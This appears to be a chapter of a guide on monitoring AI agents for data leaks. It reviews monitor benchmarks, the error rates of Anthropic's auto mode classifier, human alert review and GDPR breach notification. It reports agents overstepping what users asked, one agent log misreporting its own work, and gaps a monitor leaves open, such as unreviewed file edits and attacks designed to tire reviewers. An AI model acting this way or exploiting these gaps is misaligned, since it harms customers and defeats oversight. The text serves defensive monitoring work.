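Software can label some actions without any judgement. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) used sessions from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, which automatically checks whether the agent completed the task an attacker had planted. The paper counted a session as unsafe only if the agent completed that task. A session in which the agent reads the planted text but ignores it counts as safe. Such sessions are useful to include because a monitor that merely reacts to hostile-looking text will wrongly flag them.

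No program can look up whether the courier needed to know about the card disputes, so *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) combines two methods. Fixed checks label an action when the tool's arguments or results are enough to decide the label, and a language model labels it when the request needs interpretation. Only actions that ran can count as harmful. The paper excludes a session from the calculation if the model can't reach a verdict and there is no other violation. The excluded sessions are probably the difficult ones, so the rest may be easier than real work.

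A model's labels need checking too. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) compares GPT-4o's verdicts on 250 tasks with labels from independent human experts. Besides the share of matching labels, it reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

```
κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)
```

Here, pₒ is the share of cases on which the two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Raw agreement is a weak check when harm is rare. If two labellers each mark 5% of sessions as harmful at random, they will still agree on about 90.5% of sessions (0.95² + 0.05²), but their kappa will be about zero.

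*SafePro* (2026) had three models from different companies judge the same agents and found no sign that a judge favoured its own model. This removes one worry about using models as labellers, but three models can still make the same mistake.

Leaks pose a further problem because the same disclosure, such as the customer's income bracket, can be right or wrong depending on whether it was authorised. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests for this by placing each of 40 scenarios in four authorisation contexts, giving 160 test inputs. A monitor that has only learned to flag income details can't do well on this test.

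### Auto mode's error rates

The table shows Anthropic's March results for the quick first stage alone and for the two stages together.

| What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls flagged, out of 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, out of 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed, out of 1,000 synthetic leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

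The second stage cut the false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it let through 39 synthetic leaks that the first stage had caught. An operator who cared only about leaks would prefer the first stage alone, but it would block one in every 12 harmless calls.

The 17% corresponds to nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the true miss rate for actions like these could be one in eleven or nearly one in three. (The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, though it doesn't say so.)

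The interval for the synthetic leaks is much narrower, at 4.4% to 7.3%. But it reflects only sampling error among leaks of the kind Anthropic generated, not the possibility that real leaks look different.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits. A classifier with this weakness might treat "ask the courier where the order is" as permission to tell the courier anything about the order.

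Anthropic has changed the classifier since then, and its August 2026 figures come from different tests. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks, some of them data leaks, into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

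Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These include attacks Anthropic had already studied, so the result on the unseen ones is better evidence of improvement. Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

In another test, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than people did when they reviewed the same commands. Those commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, and many accidental leaks are less obvious.

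In a third test, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 720 attacks using planted instructions against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with auto mode switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success, so the test can't show how much the classifier added. Willison responded by asking for more independent confirmation.

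### A harder test from outside

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four chores in running software systems: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out leftover files. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the prompts for each chore vary in how precisely the user names the target, how much the action could affect, and how risky the setting is. Running the prompts in auto mode, Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus labelled the actions, and people verified the labels.

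Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Actions | Dangerous | Dangerous and missed | Harmless | Harmless but blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| 93 that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 42 | 0 |
| All 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 |

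Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to a difference in workload and don't think the two figures contradict each other. They wrote prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the action was not. Anthropic had already found that the classifier's usual mistake was to misjudge consent, and AmPermBench tests almost entirely for that mistake.

The other reason for the gap is that auto mode lets an agent edit files in the project folder without review. When the command-line tool for a chore wasn't available, the agents often got the same effect by editing the files that record the system's state. In the file-clearing tasks, where this was most common, the miss rate was 92.9%.

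These unreviewed edits account for only 51 of the 115 misses. The other 64 are more worrying, because the classifier blocked about 30% of the dangerous actions it reviewed and about 32% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts on these prompts were almost useless for telling the two apart. The labels are also open to some doubt, since careful people may disagree about whether the agent went too far when a user's request doesn't specify the target.

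None of the four chores involves sending data to anyone, so 81% is not a miss rate for leaks. The gap in coverage could still matter for leaks, though. If an agent copied a customer's record into a project file, the classifier wouldn't review that step and could only catch the leak when the agent published the file. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested a Claude Code version from the autumn, notes that permitted file operations in the working folder still skip the classifier.

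Auto mode is awkward for outsiders to test because Anthropic doesn't release its classifier separately. *Ajar* (2026) therefore tested it through Claude Code, putting each action in the agent's standing instructions so that the agent would propose it, then recording auto mode's verdict. When the same instruction was in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because the classifier treated the message as authorisation. Error rates for the same actions can therefore differ greatly depending on how a tester prompts the agent. Any action Claude declines to propose is also missing from the results, because the classifier never judges it.

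### Models as judges of recorded sessions

Other benchmarks avoid this difficulty by giving a model the record of a finished session and asking it whether the agent behaved safely. They test how well a model could do a monitor's job, without testing any particular product.

R-Judge is an early benchmark of this kind, with 564 short records. GPT-5.2 classified 90.8% of them correctly, but only 69.0% of the sessions in *ATBench*, a newer benchmark by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026). Its 1,000 synthetic sessions are on average about eight times as long as R-Judge's records, and in some of them a risk introduced early on causes harm only several turns later. Li and colleagues also made safe and unsafe versions of the same story. In the safe version the risk is absent or the agent handles it properly, so a judge can't succeed just by recognising a dangerous topic. An audit of the whole set by five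 reviewers led to corrections of five safe-or-unsafe labels.

Li and colleagues rank the judges by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of harmful sessions that the judge catches):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score, at 76.7%, but the two error rates are more useful to an operator. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

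| Judge | F1 | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 12.9% | about 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.0% | 26.2% | about 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.9% | 29.0% | about 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 20.7% | about 41% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, trained for this task | 71.1% | 11.1% | about 61% |

Gemini 3 Flash has a lower F1 than GPT-5.4 but raises less than half as many false alarms, so an operator with few reviewers might prefer it. These results are from April 2026, and newer models may do better. The safe sessions in the test closely resemble unsafe ones, so a judge that wrongly flags 20% or 40% of them would not necessarily flag the same share of ordinary traffic.

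The judges were much worse at explaining what had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 identified the source of the risk in 33.6% of the unsafe sessions and the type of failure in 13.5%. This is partly because the categories are hard to apply, since human labellers agreed on the type of failure only 67.3% of the time. A reviewer who confirms an alert should still check its stated reason.

MCPHunt is the benchmark closest to the shop's problem. It uses planted marker values to follow data as agents move it between connected services. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) ran five judges on MCPHunt's 3,615 sessions, 797 of which they labelled harmful. The table gives their results for two of the judges.

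| Judge | Harmful sessions caught | Flags that were correct | Typical time per session, all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 31.2% | 79.8% | 33 seconds |
| JEV | 69.1% | 54.7% | 1 second |

GLM-5.2 caught 88.2% of the harmful sessions in R-Judge, but a good score on a general safety benchmark doesn't guarantee that a model can spot leaks.

JEV returns choices from a fixed list, with probabilities, and writes no explanation, which helps make it fast and cheap. Wang and Gao suggest using it to choose which sessions a slower model examines. This could save a lot of money, but at these rates the slower model would never receive 31% of the harmful sessions. Wang and Gao also revised the MCPHunt labels themselves, and say that future work could use independently reviewed ones.

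Missing verdicts can inflate a monitor's score. In Wang and Gao's results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 98.7% on an earlier 500-session release of ATBench, but only on the 151 sessions for which it returned a valid verdict. When they gave no credit for missing verdicts, its score fell to 29.8%. *Same Operation, Different Permission* keeps failed outputs in its totals, which is better for anyone choosing a monitor because nobody has reviewed a session that has no verdict.

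### From error rates to a day's work

Benchmarks contain far more harm than ordinary work does. The figures in *Agent Safety From Within* show that between 41% and 53% of the sessions in five benchmarks are unsafe. This makes it easy to measure misses, but it makes a monitor's alerts look much more reliable than they would be in use. Precision depends on how common harm is:

```
precision = r(1 − m) / (r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f)
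```

Here, r is the share of actions that are harmful, m is the false negative rate and f is the false positive rate. In March, auto mode had an m of 17% and an f of 0.4%. At those rates, the precision would be 99.5% if half of all actions were harmful.

Suppose an operator's agents make a million tool calls a day, and assume 100 of them are harmful. A monitor with the same error rates flags 83 of the harmful calls and 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 4,000. The operator gets about 4,080 alerts, and only 2% of them are correct. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 340 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 40 people.

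In auto mode, a false alarm usually just makes the agent try again, so no person has to read it. An operator who wants a person to review every alert needs far fewer false alarms. The next table compares some ways to reduce them.

| Arrangement | Harmful calls among the alerts | Alerts a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93 | about 85,100 | 0.1% | about 7,090 hours |
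| Both stages | 83 | about 4,080 | 2% | 340 hours |
| Both stages and another check | 74 | about 260 | 28% | 22 hours |
| Both stages, severe alerts only | 30 | about 430 | 7% | 36 hours |

In March, auto mode's second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and kept about 89% of its correct flags. The third row assumes that another check would do equally well on the remaining alerts. That is optimistic, because the second stage has already reasoned carefully about those alerts and still flagged them. A check that uses new information, such as the customer's record or the mail server's log, is more likely to succeed than another model reading the same text.

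The last row shows the result if staff read only alerts with a severity of at least 7 out of 10, and if 30 of the 83 correct alerts and a tenth of the false ones score that high. The threshold improves precision only because the correct alerts score higher on average. Staff would not read the other 53 correct alerts, including the one about the card disputes, which had a severity of 4.

A threshold can greatly reduce the number of sessions that people must review. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents examined tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions, or about seven a day, reached the moderate level that requires human review, and none reached the highest level. One person could handle that number, and many of the sessions came from deliberate tests. However,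 the number of alerts doesn't show how many harmful sessions the monitor missed.

According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure false negative rates on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests. The example above shows why, since the monitor clears almost 996,000 calls and only 17 of them are harmful. A random 5% of the cleared calls, the proportion that OpenAI sends on from its first round of screening, would be nearly 50,000 calls and would contain, on average, less than one of the harmful ones. People would need more than 4,000 hours to read that sample. A model could read it much faster, but the estimate would then include only the harm that model could recognise.

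## What happens once an alert reaches a person?

Suppose the shop's alert about order 4417 arrives at 10:45 on 3 November, three minutes after the mail server accepted the email. The courier already has the card dispute information and the staff can't take it back, but they can still limit the harm and prevent another such email.

### Sorting the queue

Security staff often receive more alerts than they can read. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, 2026) collected 15,060 alerts in one week from one tool on a company's network, and the company ran several others.

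In tests by Uetz and colleagues on eight sets of labelled alerts, ranking by severity and four other signals put real alerts above false ones more often than ranking by severity alone. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than random order and 1 is perfect. Severity alone averaged 0.72 and varied widely between sets, while the combination averaged 0.92. The other signals were how many alerts the same machine or user had produced in a short time, how many different rules had triggered them, how rare the alert was, and how irregularly it recurred.

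The shop shouldn't copy that formula without testing it. Its signals are suited to catching attackers, who tend to do several unusual things in a short time. If the agent put the internal note in every email to a courier, the monitor would raise the same alert every day, and the formula would rank it lower because it recurred so regularly. For accidental leaks, it probably makes more sense to rank alerts by how many people's data got out and whether more is still leaving.

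The shop's alert has a severity of 4 out of 10, so it could wait a long time behind more serious ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) includes a useful measure for this, the uninvestigated rate, which is the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. A manager who counts only confirmed leaks can't tell a week without leaks from a week in which nobody checked the alerts.

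### Checking the evidence

At 09:15 the next morning, an analyst opens the alert. She reads the email, the employee's request and the mail server's record, then asks the employee whether anyone had agreed to tell the courier about the disputes. By 09:40 she is satisfied that nobody had.

The operator is right not to rely on the agent's account. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who read in an agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the basket contained only two.

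Better presentation may not solve this. The same researchers designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 12 people used it to check the agent's answers. They found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The sample was small, but participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An alert that presents the session as a tidy story could mislead an analyst in the same way.

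Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check finished work when nothing warns them of a fault. They gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were silent, meaning the code still passed the automatic checks. Although the instructions said these checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others.

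Participants who were better at Python fixed more of the faults, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The shop might therefore do better with an analyst who knows the rules on customer data than with whoever uses agents most.

Participants readily recognised faults when a check failed visibly, and an alert could help an analyst in the same way by directing her to a particular action, but she may not stay vigilant afterwards. When a silent fault came immediately after a visible one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The samples are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. Over the whole experiment, participants did about equally well on silent faults before and after seeing a visible one.

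### What people approve in the middle of a task

The largest of these experiments comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to support its decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

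The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would still have let 110 through, about 10%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this decline approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

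Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had a reason to want this result. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, which could have made them careless. But they knew they were in a study, which might have made them more careful. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these doubts to reverse the result for commands this obvious. The result is weaker evidence about subtle leaks, which the classifier would also find harder to detect.

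Anthropic scored the severity of flagged sessions from real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual sessions had a higher rate at every severity level tested.

This comparison can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users weren't assigned to a mode at random. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people may have used manual approval for more dangerous work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often ordinary sessions cause harm.

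An analyst who reviews alerts has several advantages over Anthropic's testers. Checking alerts is her job rather than an interruption to it, and she can read the surrounding session before deciding. Her queue should also contain a higher proportion of real problems, though that depends on the monitor. At the 2% precision calculated earlier from auto mode's March error rates, only one in every 50 alerts would be a real leak, which is much like a long session with one dangerous prompt. Her situation is therefore fairly close to the testers' if the monitor is poor, but much less so if it is precise.

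Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. This suggests that people scrutinise some decisions more than others, though many of the plan rejections may have had nothing to do with safety. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's ability to intervene once a problematic action was visible didn't improve as much.

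### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Hospitals have decades of experience with alerts that people ignore. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, but doctors can override the warnings. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, defines alert fatigue as a decline in doctors' response to a type of alert when they see it repeatedly. It cites a study of two large medical centres in which the override rate for drug allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

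*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* examined records from a teaching hospital's emergency department. Doctors overrode 65,616 of 102,887 alerts (63.8%). They used some judgment, overriding 57.1% of alerts for the most seriously ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill. Senior doctors also overrode fewer alerts than trainees did.

A doctor who knows that a patient tolerates a drug may be right to override an alert about it. High override rates could therefore mean that the alerts are poor, that doctors are tired of them, or both. Each problem can also make the other worse. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can turn overriding into a habit, so that clinicians miss real dangers. Medical alerts usually interrupt a doctor who is trying to prescribe, which makes them more like Claude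 Code's prompts than like the shop's queue. But the shop's analyst could develop the same habit if nearly every alert she opened was false.

She could also make the opposite mistake and trust the monitor too much. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of seeking or evaluating the evidence. An analyst with this bias might confirm a leak because the alert is marked "Confidence: high", or leave a serious one until Friday because the monitor rated it a 4. An attacker could exploit both weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on anticipated attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

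The shop could hide the monitor's confidence until the analyst has recorded her own verdict. It could also add a few invented leaks to the queue, as Anthropic's vendor did with its prompts, and count how many she catches. Both measures take staff time, but the second would give the shop a catch rate for its own reviewers, which none of these studies can provide.

### Reading other people's sessions

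To check the alert, the analyst has to read an employee's request and part of a customer's record. If the monitor raises many false alarms, most of the sessions she opens contain no leak. Random checks for missed leaks intrude further on privacy, because staff read sessions that nobody suspects.

The rule for internal transfers also applies to alerts. If the analyst needs one sentence but the monitor shows her the customer's whole record, the monitor has disclosed data she didn't need.

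Anthropic limited the intrusion in its comparison of real sessions by using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data, and by having a model do the grading. However, people who agree may work differently from people who don't, and a model's mistakes can go unnoticed unless somebody checks a sample. Using only consenting accounts is also of little use to the shop, which has to investigate a leak whether or not the customer agreed to help improve its monitor.

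The shop could instead reveal the session in stages. The analyst starts with the alert, where the monitor has masked the sensitive words. If she can't decide from that, she opens the full email, and then the whole session if she records a reason. The software logs each time she opens more, so a colleague can notice if she is browsing. Masking works well for "Customer has disputed [masked]", because the visible words show that the sentence shouldn't have gone to a courier, but less well for a rambling note whose meaning depends on the hidden part.

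Deleting old sessions also protects people, but the shop may need them to find out how long a leak has lasted. It could delete most sessions after a fixed period and keep those linked to an alert until somebody closes the alert.

### Stopping the agent and finding the data

In a severe case, staff should stop the agent before they finish checking, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a continuing leak. The shop only needs to turn off the agent's `send_email` tool. Employees can still use the agent to look up orders and can write to couriers themselves. Ending only the session that sent the email wouldn't help, because the next session would receive the same records and could make the same mistake.

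| Step | Loss it can prevent | Loss it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the email tool | Further emails with the note in them | Emails already sent |
| Replace exposed passwords and tokens | Use of them after the replacement | Anything somebody did with them before |
| Ask the recipient to delete the data | Further reading and forwarding, if the recipient complies | What people there have already read |
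| Tell the people affected | Harm they can still protect themselves from | The disclosure itself |
| Correct the tool or the rule | The same leak happening again | This leak |

Usually nothing can be done about data once it has been sent. The main exception is credentials, which can be revoked. The company in the NordLayer case could make its exposed passwords useless by replacing them, though it would also have to check whether anyone had used them in the meantime. The shop can't do the same for its customer, because it can't change the fact that she disputed two payments.

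Next, the analyst looks for other copies of the data. Suppose she searches the log of sent mail for the wording of internal notes and finds 36 more emails like this one since September, addressed to two couriers. The alert now concerns 37 customers, so its severity should go up. She asks both couriers to delete the messages, say whether they forwarded them, and confirm this in writing. The shop can't verify their answers, and copies may survive in backups.

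This case is easy because the log lists the addresses. If the agent had posted the notes in a public repository, the shop might never learn who read them.

### Telling the regulator and the customers

A leak of personal data can start a legal deadline. The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security, accidental or not, that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data, among other outcomes. According to *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), from the EU's board of data protection regulators (EDPB), a breach can also arise from a company's internal processing, with no outside attacker. An agent can therefore cause a breach by including too much personal data in an email.

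Under Article 33, the shop must notify the regulator of a breach because it is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It must do so promptly and, if it can, within 72 hours of learning of the breach, according to GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*. If it takes longer, it must explain the delay. The shop doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A processor, such as a supplier that runs the agent for the shop, must tell the shop about a breach without undue delay.

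Regulators treat a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. On that view, the shop became aware at about 09:40 on 4 November, when the analyst finished her check, and has until 09:40 on Saturday 7 November to give notice. Leaving the alert unopened for a week to gain time would be risky, because the GDPR also requires companies to have measures that establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. In *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines*, a summary of the same board's guidelines on example breaches, the law firm Wyrick Robbins also warns that a company probably can't delay its notice until it has fully assessed the risk.

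Article 33 allows the shop to supply the information in phases. It might report the first email, then add the other 36 once it has found them. It also has to document the facts, effects and remedy for every breach, including those it doesn't report, according to the text in Advisera's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*.

Whether this leak requires a notice is debatable. The shop would have a fair argument that any risk was unlikely if the leak had involved one customer and a courier that quickly confirmed deletion. The argument is weaker here because the leak involved 37 customers and one of the couriers hasn't replied.

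Article 34 requires the shop to tell the customers only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. The regulator can also order the shop to tell them. The EDPB wants people to know how to protect themselves, and such advice is very useful after a password leaks but much less useful after a payment dispute does. Even when the shop doesn't have to tell the customers, it may decide to, since they would probably want to know.

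The EU may relax these rules. On 21 October 2026, its member states' governments agreed a position that would give companies 96 hours to report a breach and require reports only of breaches likely to result in a high risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The European Commission had proposed both changes in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament won't begin until its members agree their own position. The 72-hour rule therefore still applies. Under the proposed threshold, the shop probably wouldn't have to report this leak to the regulator. The EU's proposal wouldn't change Britain's own version of the GDPR.

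Other laws can require reports in addition to a GDPR notice. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, gives the example of NIS 2, an EU cybersecurity law that requires certain important organisations to report significant incidents to a different authority.

### Correcting the cause

The most reliable fix is to change what `get_order` returns. If the agent receives only the order number and delivery address for a courier enquiry, it has no internal note to paste. The shop should also give the monitor the rule it lacked, that internal notes don't go to outside companies.

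It can then test the monitor on the 37 emails and on legitimate emails to couriers, which the monitor should let through. Both sets should include cases that nobody used when writing the rule. Cases that the monitor caught before also need retesting, because in Anthropic's work with Apollo, the improved classifier missed about 2% of the attacks that the previous version had caught.

False alarms also call for corrections, which can weaken the monitor. If the alert had been false, the analyst might have added an exception for the courier's address to prevent similar alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. The shop could give each exception an owner and an expiry date, so that someone has to decide whether to renew it.

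A run of dismissals shouldn't automatically create an exception. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, notes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, not preference. It also recommends letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. The analyst needs the second option here, because blocking only this email to the courier would leave the agent free to send the same note to a marketing company.

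Before turning the email tool back on, she has the agent draft several courier enquiries without sending them. She closes the alert once the drafts contain only the order number and address, the breach record is complete, and the second courier has replied.
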